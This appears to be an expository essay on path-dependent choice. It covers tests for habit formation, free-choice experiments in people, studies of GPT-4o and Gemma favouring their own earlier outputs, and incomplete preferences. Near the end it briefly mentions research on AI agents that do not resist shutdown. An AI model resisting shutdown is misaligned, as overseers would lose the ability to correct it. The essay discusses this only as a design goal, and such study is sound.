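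Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later. Past smoking makes the next cigarette more desirable but also raises its full price, so this happens only if the first effect outweighs the second. That is more likely for people who care little about the future, and for goods whose effects wear off quickly. If the addiction is strong enough, moderate smoking becomes unstable. Someone who smokes slightly more than a certain amount smokes more and more, while someone who smokes slightly less drifts towards zero. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke only a little, and why people end strong addictions by going cold turkey.

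This smoker's choices depend on past choices, yet the smoker has a single stable ranking of whole lifetimes of consumption. An observer who looks only at today's choice between tobacco and milk will see a preference that shifts with the past.

The theory of rational addiction predicts that people will smoke less today if they expect cigarettes to cost more later. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds the earlier evidence for this very fragile and offers a better test, using cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet put into effect. Consumption fell after a future increase was announced. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but they can do so without carrying out a lifetime plan. Critics of the theory object that many addicts are ambivalent and want more self-control than they have.

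The usual statistical tests of rational addiction also rely on strong assumptions, such as a quadratic utility function. Demuynck and Verriest (2012), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, cite Auld and Grootendorst, who applied the standard method to national consumption totals and found milk more addictive than cigarettes. Such totals tend to change slowly from year to year, which can produce false evidence of habit under this method.

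### Prices that nobody charges

*Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) derives what the model implies for purchases, assuming only that u has diminishing returns and some smoothness. The household foresees future prices and plans its spending within one lifetime budget. Let pₜ be the prices of ordinary goods and Pₜ the price of tobacco, all discounted to the first period at the interest rate.

The household buys each ordinary good until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. For tobacco, it has to count two effects. Let sₜ be what one more unit is worth to the household in period t itself, and let hₜ₊₁ be what having smoked that unit is worth to it in the following period. If smoking does harm later, hₜ₊₁ is negative. The household stops buying where

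Pₜ = sₜ + hₜ₊₁.

The economist sees only Pₜ. The two terms on the right are shadow prices, which affect the household's choice but which no shop charges. If a pack costs 5 and the smoker values the later harm at 2, the last pack bought must be worth 7 to the smoker today.

Diminishing returns supply the rest of the test. They imply that utility at any other bundle is no higher than a straight-line extrapolation from the bundle the household chose. For every pair of periods s and t, with Uₜ for utility in period t, this gives

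Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + (λ/βᵗ⁻¹) · [pₜ·(cₛ − cₜ) + sₜ(aₛ − aₜ) + hₜ(aₛ₋₁ − aₜ₋₁)].

β is the discount factor, which measures how much the household cares about the next period relative to this one, and λ is what an extra unit of lifetime wealth is worth to it. A household passes if some combination of shadow prices, utility numbers and a discount factor satisfies all these inequalities, with the shadow prices adding up to the market prices as above. Crawford proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient. For a fixed β the problem is linear, so a computer can solve it in a finite number of steps. Crawford repeated the calculation for closely spaced values of β.

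These inequalities resemble Afriat's, but the test is easier to pass in one way and harder in another. It is easier because the shadow prices are unknown. It is harder because a household with one lifetime budget has a single value of money, λ, whereas Afriat allowed a different value, λₜ, in every period. Data can therefore satisfy GARP and fail the habits test, or the reverse. Setting every h to zero gives the life-cycle model, in which the household plans ahead but has no habits.

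### The two purchases again

The agent that bought (2,4) at prices (1,2) and then (4,2) at prices (2,1) violated GARP, but these two purchases cannot refute a model in which habits last one period. The model's inequalities include the previous period's consumption, and nobody recorded what the agent consumed before the first purchase. The first purchase can therefore serve only as the past consumption for the second. This leaves one observation to test, and a single observation cannot violate the inequalities.

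Looking up the missing earlier purchase would not help either. Suppose the first good is habit-forming and each unit does harm worth 2 in the next period. Suppose also that there is no interest or discounting and that the second purchase has no later effect.

| Market prices | Prices including later harm | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (3,2) | 14 | 16 | (2,4) |
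| (2,1) | (2,1) | 8 | 10 | (4,2) |

At market prices, the agent overpaid by 2 each time. Once we include the later harm, it saved 2 on the first occasion and overpaid by 2 on the second. These amounts balance, and the inequalities have a solution whatever the agent bought beforehand, provided a unit of past consumption does the same harm both times. The agent bought little of the first good when it was cheap because it was considering the later harm.

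We chose the harm of 2 to make the numbers work, and nothing in the two purchases supports it. A longer record would limit which harms we could choose, because the harm that explains why a household bought so little in one period must appear again as the effect of past consumption in the next, and must fit that period's purchases too.

### How often would a random shopper pass?

Crawford applied the test to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, using a survey from 1985 to 1997 that covered 14 groups of goods and followed each household for up to eight quarters. Only 4.6% of the households passed the life-cycle test. Adding a one-quarter tobacco habit raised this to 24.4%, and a two-quarter habit to 91.3%. With two-quarter habits in tobacco and one-quarter habits in everything else, all but three households passed.

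A higher pass rate may not be evidence for a model. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, warn that a pass may be a success for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". Interpreting a pass therefore requires knowing the test's power, the probability that it rejects the model when the model is false. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a consumer who passes the test on ten purchases with a student who passes a ten-question exam by guessing every answer.

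Calculating power requires deciding what a consumer who doesn't fit the model would do. Crawford followed a 1987 proposal by Bronars and simulated shoppers who spend the same budgets at random. Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success is the share of real households who pass minus the share of random shoppers who pass. Crawford's figures give the following results.

| Model | Households that pass | Random shoppers that pass | Difference in points |
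|---|---|---|---|
| No habits, each quarter's budget taken as given (GARP) | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| No habits, lifetime plan | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit, one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit, two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One-quarter habits in all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

GARP fits the data well here mostly because the test is so hard to fail. Crawford suggests this may be because prices varied too little. If a household can afford more of everything in one quarter than in another, its budget lines for the two quarters don't cross, and its purchases in those quarters can't conflict.

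Random shoppers pass the test for a one-quarter tobacco habit as often as smokers do, so the habit model is not a clear improvement on the life-cycle model. This also casts doubt on what Crawford inferred about the households that passed. Crawford used their shadow prices to compare the value of current and past smoking, and found that the two were about equally important for the median household. But the same calculation would have attributed tobacco habits to the quarter of random shoppers who pass.

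A failure can be just as uninformative, because the test requires an exact fit to imprecise data. Crawford used national prices and one average interest rate, although households borrow on different terms. For half of the households that failed the one-quarter test, changing the interest rate by about half a percentage point was enough to make their purchases fit.

### A habit that fades

Demuynck and Verriest returned to the same survey with a habit closer to Becker and Murphy's. The stock of past smoking follows

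Aₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Aₜ + Qₜ,

where Q is the amount of tobacco bought and δ is the share of the stock that wears off each quarter. If δ is 1, only the last quarter counts, which is the one-quarter habit again. With a smaller δ, every past quarter counts, but always through this one number. The two-quarter habit has a shorter memory but is more flexible, because each of the two past quarters can have its own separate effect.

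Demuynck and Verriest had no record of how much these households had smoked before the survey began, which is a version of the initial-conditions problem. They estimated the starting stock from the first two quarters by assuming that it grew at the same rate as tobacco purchases. They also repeated each test allowing for limits on borrowing, because a household that cannot borrow may seem to plan badly when it is only short of cash.

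The sample was 671 households that bought tobacco in all eight quarters. Each cell below gives the share of households that passed, followed by the share of random shoppers that passed.

| Tobacco habit | Borrowing unrestricted | Borrowing possibly limited |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 25.9% / 22.6% | 74.2% / 70.5% |
| Two quarters | 94.0% / 95.7% | 99.7% / 99.5% |
| Fading stock | 52.6% / 37.6% | 86.9% / 78.9% |

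The model with a two-quarter habit and limited borrowing has by far the highest pass rate, but it also fits 99.5% of random shoppers, so that pass rate is almost no evidence for it. The model with a fading stock and unrestricted borrowing fits only about half the households, but that is 15 percentage points more than chance, the largest gap in the table.

This is moderate evidence for a fading habit. The margin is not large, and the ranking of the models is unsettled, since the two-quarter habit beat chance by 11.5 points in Crawford's larger sample but did slightly worse than chance here. Random shoppers are also easy to beat, because real households have routines and regular needs, and a model could capture some of that regularity without being right about habits. A more realistic benchmark, which Gauthier and colleagues attribute to Andreoni and co-authors, draws the simulated choices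 from what people in the data bought.

### Cereal, sugar and salt

Someone who craves sugar might satisfy the craving with several brands of cereal. The habit is then for a characteristic the products share, so a test that looks for habits in each product separately may miss it. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (Auer, 2026) extends Crawford's test to this case. The extended test treats each cereal as a bundle of measured characteristics and requires its price to equal the combined value of those characteristics to the household, including any later effect of the habit-forming ones.

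Auer uses the example of a temporary sugar tax to show why the later effect matters. A consumer buys 2 units of sugar in the first period and 3 in the second, and eating sugar increases the later desire for it. A tax that applies only in the first period reduces these purchases to 1.8 and 2.9 units. Purchases fall in the second period even though the tax has ended, because the consumer has a weaker habit. An economist who ignored habits could predict the first drop correctly but would miss the second.

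The data cover 801 cereal products bought by 2,282 households in two American towns in 2010 and 2011. Auer described each product by 23 characteristics, such as sugar, fibre and brand, and in the main version treated sugar and sodium as habit-forming.

| What tastes are about | Habits | Households that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics | Sugar and sodium | 54.69% |
| Characteristics | Sugar only | 54.60% |
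| Characteristics | Sodium only | 54.65% |
| Characteristics | All 23 | 54.69% |
| Characteristics | None | 52.37% |
| Products | All products | 99.56% |
| Products | None | 92.59% |

The last row still assumes a lifetime budget. Without that assumption, in a plain GARP test on products, 99.69% of households pass.

Households may care about what is in their cereal even when their purchases fail a test that assumes they do. The test requires a single set of values for sugar, fibre and the other characteristics to explain the prices of all the cereals a household buys, whereas a test based on tastes for products lets each cereal have its own value. A household that buys two cereals with nearly identical measured contents at clearly different prices therefore fails before its behaviour over time is considered. This happens often because shops run promotions and charge more for some packages.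 The mismatches are mostly small. In most periods, price changes totalling less than a dollar would remove them, while the average household spent about 22 dollars on cereal per period.

This also explains why it hardly matters which characteristics form habits. A sugar habit splits the value of sugar into a present part and a later part, but the two must still add up to a single value per gram. Adding habits to the model therefore can't explain prices that are inconsistent without them.

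Fifty-three households fail the test when the model leaves out habits and pass when it includes them. The changes could only go in this direction, because the model without habits is the special case in which the later effects are zero, and any household that passes the special case also passes the general one. Auer nevertheless emphasises the direction and reports a tiny p-value. The more useful result is that including habits also brought behaviour closer to consistency among households whose prices did fit together, but this too is weak evidence, since a more flexible model always fits at least as well. When Auer slightly altered the households' prices and quantities at random, the altered choices were also very close to consistent, so the data could hardly have revealed bad planning. In a typical period a household bought only two different products, which leaves little to compare. Auer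 does not claim to have found large sugar or sodium habits. Stockpiling could also cause the pattern, because the records show when households bought cereal and not when they ate it.

The characteristics test is therefore demanding, but mainly in what it requires of prices. Its lower pass rate is weak evidence about habits, and so is the 99.56% pass rate of the products test. An economist who wants to learn about habits needs a test that households without habits would often fail, and a high rejection rate among random shoppers doesn't guarantee that.

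*Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) compares habit formation with anticipation, in which people's enjoyment today depends on what they expect to consume later. Without assumptions about the form of utility, the two models are equivalent for any finite record of prices, interest rates and consumption. A household passes either both tests or neither, so the habits test has no power against a consumer driven by anticipation.

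## People and language models that favour what they have already chosen

Economists who test for habits usually have to work with purchases they can't control, but psychologists can ask people how much they like some things, have them choose, and then ask again. Jack Brehm did this in 1956 to test whether choosing something makes people like it more, and researchers have recently run related experiments on language models. Both people and models tend to favour what they chose earlier. In people, though, the standard experiment can give this result even when choosing hasn't changed what they like.

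### Rate, choose, rate again

In Brehm's free-choice experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. Psychologists call the sum of these two changes the spread. If someone first rates two posters 5 out of 10, chooses one, and later rates it 6 and the other 4, the spread is 2.

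*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes two theories of how choosing could change what people like. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something they liked, and they ease the discomfort by liking it less. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they like partly by looking at what they did, so someone who chose a Monet concludes that they must like Monet.

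Either way, the choice itself changes the ranking, so this is a case of state dependence. An observer who sees someone repeatedly choose the same poster would be right that the person now prefers it, but the person may not have preferred it when they first chose it.

### A spread with no change in preference

Chen and Risen objected, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), that Brehm's experiment can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose two posters are worth 6 and 4 to someone who happens to rate both 5, because ratings are noisy. They choose the poster worth 6, then rate both again, this time at 6 and 4. The gap between the ratings has grown by 2, as dissonance theory predicts, even though the person's preferences never changed.

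The researcher learned from the choice about a preference that already existed, much as one can learn about a household's tastes from its first recorded purchase when tastes differ between households and are stable over time. Even if the person takes the better poster only three times in four, the average spread is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. The spread averages zero only if the choice is unrelated to preference, as when someone tosses a coin.

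For items with equal first ratings, the general argument is short. Call the items i and j, and let D be the amount by which i's second rating exceeds j's. If preferences are stable and nothing else distinguishes the items, D is zero on average. But people who choose i tend to like i more, relative to j, than people who choose j do, so D is higher on average among those who choose i. Since the two groups together average zero,

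E[D | i chosen] > 0 > E[D | j chosen].

Whichever item people choose will therefore be ahead, on average, in the second rating.

Chen and Risen stated their theorem for unequal first ratings too. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. When the first ratings are unequal, noise can also shrink the gap between them. For example, someone who values two posters at 6 and 4 might first rate them 7 and 3, choose the better one, and later rate them 6 and 4, which gives a spread of −2. So stable preferences don't guarantee a positive spread. The worry is greatest for closely matched items, which experimenters usually offer.

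A simulation by Izuma and Murayama supports this. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences and noisy ratings, and found a clear spread for pairs with equal first ratings but no noticeable spread for easy choices between a liked and a disliked item. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because people have little to feel uncomfortable about after an easy choice. Psychologists had often tested the theory by comparing hard choices with easy ones, but they can't use this comparison to distinguish a real effect from the artefact.

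Studies that record only choices can go wrong in the same way. In 2007 Egan, Santos and Bloom tested four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys with three items, A, B and C, that each participant seemed to like equally. Participants who chose A over B then chose between B and C. Children who had rejected B took it 37% of the time, compared with 53% for children who had received an item at random. Rejecting B seems to have made it less attractive to them.

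Chen and Risen explain the result by counting rankings. Of the six ways to rank three items, only ABC, ACB and CAB are compatible with choosing A over B, and C is above B in two of these three. If the children had slight preferences that the first test missed, they would choose B over C about a third of the time even if their preferences never changed.

### Moving the choice to the end

To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen varied when people made a choice. The first group ranked 15 art prints, chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th, and ranked all 15 again. The second group ranked the prints twice before making this choice. The later choice reveals about as much about a person's preferences as the earlier one, but it can't have affected rankings that were already complete. Any spread in the second group must therefore come from the artefact, and only the extra spread in the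 first group can be an effect of choosing.

| Experiment | Spread, choice between the rankings | Spread, choice after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 80 people, who expected to receive one of 12 prints they chose | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 people, who expected to receive the print they chose | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the experiment with 80 people, the difference between the groups was well within what chance would produce. Researchers used to drop everyone who chose the item they had ranked lower, and compare the rest with the full control group. Chen and Risen would have reported an effect if they had done this, because that comparison gives a statistically significant difference on their data. When the prize was certain, the proper comparison suggested an effect of choosing, but it was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

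The control also casts doubt on a well-known finding about memory. In 2001, Lieberman and colleagues found a spread in people with amnesia, which suggested that choosing can change people's preferences even if they don't remember choosing. But rankings also spread among the participants who ranked the prints twice before choosing, when they had no choice to remember.

Later studies with better controls have found a real but smaller effect. Izuma and Murayama combined four of them and got an average of d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional experiments. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.) In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found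 no evidence that publication bias explains it.

Some researchers have instead used choices that can't reveal any preference. Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen for 2 milliseconds, and asked them to pick one. The screen actually showed nonsense strings. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked, though the evidence was borderline. Their ratings didn't change when a computer had picked for them.

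Choosing therefore seems to raise people's ratings of what they chose by a modest amount. It is less clear whether choosing changes what they would choose later with something at stake. *Does choice change preferences?*, which describes an experiment with real incentives, lists hypothetical choices, deception and unreliable measures of preference as typical problems in this literature.

### GPT-4o writes about Putin

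Psychologists also study dissonance by getting people to write essays arguing for a view they don't hold, which the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) calls the induced compliance procedure. People often move towards the view they argued for, especially if they believe they chose freely to write the essay.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions", and asked four questions about Putin, such as how good a leader he is. Across 150 conversations, ratings of Putin were 2.16 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay than after the control essay, and 1.80 lower after a hostile one.

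The researchers then ran 900 more conversations to test the effect of choice. In half, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told the model it could choose freely, but that they already had more essays of one kind and the other kind would be more useful. The table gives the average rating of Putin, scaled so that the average over all conversations is zero and the standard deviation is one.

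| Essay | After an order | After an apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between the two Putin essays was 1.76 after an order and 2.32 after an apparent choice. So the essay had about three quarters of its effect even when the model had no apparent choice.

These gaps have Cohen's d values of 3.23 and 4.18, which Lehr and colleagues describe as enormous by the standards of research on people. That comparison doesn't mean much, because d divides the gap by how much the scores vary within each group, and scores from rerunning a single model probably vary much less than scores from people with different opinions of Putin.

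The Chen–Risen artefact is unlikely to matter here. If everyone writes the essay they are asked for, writing it reveals nothing about what they thought beforehand. GPT-4o rarely refused, although the researchers discarded and reran the conversations in which it did. They also considered whether the model wrote better essays when offered a choice and was then more persuaded by them. They had another model, Claude 3.5, grade all 600 Putin essays, and the effect of choice was about as large after they controlled for the grades.

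Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may be a "context window effect", in which favourable text makes more favourable text likely. They argue that this would not explain why an apparent choice strengthens the shift. They attribute this strengthening to something in GPT-4o that functions like a human sense of self, and say that this does not imply consciousness.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey disagree in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025). They repeated the first experiment in three versions, and in some conversations they supplied the essay themselves. In every version, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay, whether or not the model had written it. This is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't require the model to have done anything. But they didn't repeat the comparison between ordering the model to write an essay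 and letting it choose, so their data don't explain the extra shift that came with choice. They point out that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and that Lehr and colleagues have not shown that the choice effect is any different.

In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human and say that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

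The point about wording is serious because the two prompts differ in more than whether they offer a choice. The choice prompt also explains what the researchers need and is phrased as a request, while the other is phrased as an order. A cleaner test would put the same finished essay in every conversation and change only a sentence about whether the model had chosen to write it, using many phrasings of that sentence.

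### A model that can see its first answer

The effects of a one-letter answer are easier to interpret than those of an essay, whose arguments and tone might carry over into later text. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. In a second message, they passed on advice that they said came from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They had made up the other model, its advice, which could agree with the first answer, contradict it or be blank, and its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%.

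In half the conversations, the model could see its first answer when it gave its final one. In the other half, the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx", which is like making a person forget what they just chose. This serves the same purpose as Chen and Risen's control. The first answer is equally good evidence of what the model already believed whether or not the researchers later hide it, so a difference between the two conditions must come from the model seeing that answer.

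The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, on 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The table shows how often its final answer differed from its first.

| Test | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities, all advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Real cities, contradicting advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
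| First answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed roughly one hidden answer in eight. Such changes come from random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

Kumaran and colleagues call the tendency to stay with a visible answer a choice-supportive bias. The bias also affected the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two options. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, its confidence stayed almost exactly where it should have been.

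Gemma wasn't stubborn in general, though. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time contradicts it. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contradicting advice moved its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. An overreaction of that size would take the model in this example down to about 0.37, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma had close to the correct effect. How often the model keeps an answer therefore depends on two errors that pull in opposite directions, and an observer who only counts changed answers can't separate them.

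The researchers tested whether Gemma was only copying the letter it could see. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it should always get right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted errors but only 8.8% of its own answers, so it was taking the question into account. But it kept about a quarter of the errors, though some of the advice may have encouraged this.

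The bias was about as large as before in the test with invented cities, where all the relevant facts were in the context. This suggests that the bias doesn't come from the model giving more weight to text in its context than to facts it learned in training.

The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma could still have copied the answer, so its presence in the context can't fully explain the bias. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. They also suggest that a visible answer may stand in for the evidence that led to it. This explanation is close to self-perception theory and doesn't require a drive. Gemma might have treated its earlier answer as a sign of what it knew, and given less weight to an answer from a model it knew little about. This would still be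 an error, because an answer sampled from the model's own probabilities adds no information about the city. Whether earlier steps are the agent's own also matters for search agents that continue along a dead end.

This result need not conflict with the finding by Cummins and colleagues that an essay shifted the ratings regardless of who wrote it. An essay about Putin gives any reader arguments and a tone to pick up, whereas a bare "b" is worth following only if there is some reason to trust whoever chose it.

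Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't run the full analysis on a small DeepSeek model because it didn't follow the advice. Developers have since released much more capable models, in which this bias and GPT-4o's response to an apparent choice may be different.

### Preference, confidence or text

Questions about latitude have correct answers, so the experiment on Gemma shows a change in confidence and gives no evidence of a change in preference. If the model prefers anything here, it prefers to answer correctly, whether or not it can see its first answer. Seeing that answer changes only its beliefs, as with the diner who thinks Vesuvio is closed.

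GPT-4o's ratings of Putin are closer to preferences because they are evaluations. But most of the shift in them occurred without any apparent choice, and they also shifted when someone else supplied the essay, so the simplest explanation for most of the shift is the text in the context. The shift would also have disappeared in a fresh context, because Lehr and colleagues had switched off ChatGPT's memory feature.

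Researchers could test more directly whether choosing changes a model's preferences. They could take two tasks that a model picks about equally often in fresh contexts, randomly select one, insert a record of the model having chosen it, and offer both again. Because the recorded choice is random, it carries no information about the model's earlier preferences, so the Chen–Risen artefact can't arise. If the model then favours the task in the record, researchers could attribute the same choice to another model to test whether it matters whose choice it was.

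Even then, the model might be using the record as evidence that one task is easier or more useful. To check this, researchers could describe both tasks in full, including how hard they are and what they achieve. If the effect disappears, the model was probably using its earlier choice as information about the tasks. If it remains, a change in preference is more plausible, though the change may last only while the choice is in the context.

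## An agent that will not trade in either direction

An agent's choices can depend on its past even when nothing in that past has changed what it likes or believes. This can happen if the agent has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Someone might have no preference between a flat by the sea and a flat near their friends, and still have none after the rent on the flat by the sea drops by a dollar. If they had found the two flats exactly equally good, the dollar would have made them prefer the one by the sea.

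An agent that must choose between options it doesn't rank has to decide by something other than preference. It might keep what it already has, or base the choice on what it turned down earlier. Its choices then vary with its history while its preferences stay the same.

### A committee that orders pizza

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes such an agent in *Why Subagents?* (2019). It likes pepperoni or mushroom pizza better than plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It will not trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

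An observer who reads each refusal as a strict preference will find a contradiction, because the agent chose pepperoni over mushroom one day and mushroom over pepperoni another. No utility function over toppings can produce both choices. Indifference doesn't explain the refusals either, since an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free. The agent's choices depend on which pizza it already has, so they are path dependent in the sense defined at the start.

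The usual objection to inconsistent preferences is that they allow a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. An agent with circular preferences will pay a little for each swap and end up back where it began with less money. This can't happen to the pizza agent, because it trades only for something it ranks higher and its ranking isn't circular, so it never returns to a pizza it has given up.

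Wentworth represents the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Each pizza has two scores: (0,0) for cheese, (1,0) for pepperoni, (0,1) for mushroom and (1,1) for both. One member cares only about the first score and the other only about the second, so the committee accepts a trade only if neither score falls. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom lowers the first score, and the reverse swap lowers the second, so the committee rejects both.

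According to Wentworth, a committee of this kind can represent any ranking without circles. If there are finitely many options, a finite committee is enough. The smallest number of members that works is called the ranking's order dimension, which is two for the pizzas. But this doesn't show that the agent has separate parts, since a single person who judges food by taste and health, with no rate of exchange between them, would behave the same way. Wentworth suspects that human minds do contain several negotiating optimisers, but offers this only as a hypothesis.

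### Hidden state, and a market that stays where it is

Some agents seem to change their preferences depending on how they arrived at a choice. Wentworth's example is someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can describe this person with fixed preferences if we split New York into two states, one for each route. The person can't move directly between these two states, so they never have a preference between them, which leaves their ranking incomplete.

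A model with a hidden state can fit any behaviour, just as a ranking that varies freely with history can, so it is informative only when we can say what the hidden state is.

In a financial market, the hidden state is how wealth is divided among the traders. Suppose Ann always keeps half her wealth in shares and Bob keeps a tenth of his. If they have 100 each, together they hold 60 in shares. If Ann then wins 50 from Bob in a bet, she has 150, he has 50, and they hold 75 + 5 = 80 in shares. Prices and total wealth haven't changed, yet the pair now wants a different portfolio. Ann won't give the 50 back, and Bob wouldn't have given it to her without the bet, so the pair keeps whatever division of wealth it has. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, which would be a single utility maximiser whose choices matched those of the whole group.

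### Economists on keeping what one has

Economists modelled this behaviour before Wentworth's pizza example. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, credits Bewley and Mandler with a rule under which people keep what they have unless they find something they prefer. Gerasimou combines this rule with a framework from Masatlioglu and Ok, in which a choice problem consists of a menu and sometimes a status quo. In the notation c(A,h), their h records only what the person currently has.

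Gerasimou distinguishes status quo bias from putting off a decision. Someone with no insurance who can't decide between two policies stays uninsured, but they haven't judged being uninsured to be better than either policy. If someone already has one of the policies and keeps it after comparing it with the other, they have treated the status quo as one of the options.

An observer who ignores this difference can find contradictions that aren't there. Suppose Eve prefers w to x and y, can't compare w with z, and chooses something only if she prefers it to everything else on offer. She takes w when offered w, x and y, but takes nothing when offered w and z. If the observer records "nothing" as an ordinary option, Eve chose w over nothing and then nothing over w, which violates the weak axiom even though she followed the same preferences both times.

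In Gerasimou's own model, an option is choosable if nothing available is preferred to it and, as an added requirement, it is preferred to at least one other available option. If no option meets both conditions, one version of the model lets the person choose anything and another lets them defer the choice. This explains the attraction effect in human choice. Suppose x and y are unranked, and a shop adds a decoy that is worse than y but unranked against x. Only y is now preferred to another option, so only y is choosable, and experiments find that people choose y more often when the decoy is present. An agent's choice between unranked options can therefore depend on the other available options as well as on what it holds.

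### Giving something up and being offered less

Knowing what an agent holds isn't always enough to predict its choice. Suppose an agent slightly prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank B against either. It could trade A+ for B, and then B for A, without either trade going against its preferences. It would end up with A when it could have kept A+.

An agent that always keeps the status quo avoids this money pump by refusing the first trade. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has no preference will make both trades one time in four. An agent can also accept the first trade safely if it never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down, has proposed this rule for such agents. He discusses it in a 2023 comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, a later post by Wentworth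 and David Lorell.

Under this rule, an agent that gave up A+ for B will refuse to trade B for A, because A is worse than the A+ it turned down. An agent that began with B may accept the same trade, even though it has the same preferences. The agents choose differently because only the first remembers rejecting A+, and that history need not show up in what they own. A language-model agent that followed the rule could still end up with A after giving up A+ if its context no longer recorded that A+ had been available.

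The rule never makes a well-informed agent act against its preferences. If it did, the agent would have to pass over Y, because Y is worse than some X it turned down earlier, and take Z although it prefers Y to Z. But then Z is worse than X too, so everything left after the agent turned down X was worse than X. An agent that foresaw this would have taken X. The argument assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices.

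Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who wrote a book on money pumps, objects that the agent has no reason to follow the rule when it matters. By then A+ is gone, B is no better than A, and the agent's earlier options shouldn't affect its choice. If Gustafsson is right, following the rule may be irrational. That matters less for predicting or interpreting an agent's behaviour, because a designer could certainly build an agent that follows the rule whether or not it has good reason to.

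### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023) develops a more general rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent compares whole plans and rules out every plan that is worse than another available plan, then every plan that is exactly as good as one it has ruled out. A remaining plan is permissible unless another remaining plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

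In the example, an agent that starts with A+ can plan to end up with A+, B or A. It rules out A because A+ is better. If it later has traded A+ for B and must choose between B and A, neither option is worse than the other. But B was acceptable at the start and A was not, so the agent has to keep B. The earlier comparison matters only when the current one leaves more than one acceptable option, so the agent never has to choose something worse than another option it still has.

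Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycle of "at least as good" steps in which at least one step is a strict preference. Filling in the missing comparisons can produce a complete and transitive ranking if and only if this condition holds. GARP has the same form, but it applies to the preferences an observer infers from purchases. The agent's preferences must also stay the same over time, and the agent must know the structure of the choices ahead or at least have probabilities for them.

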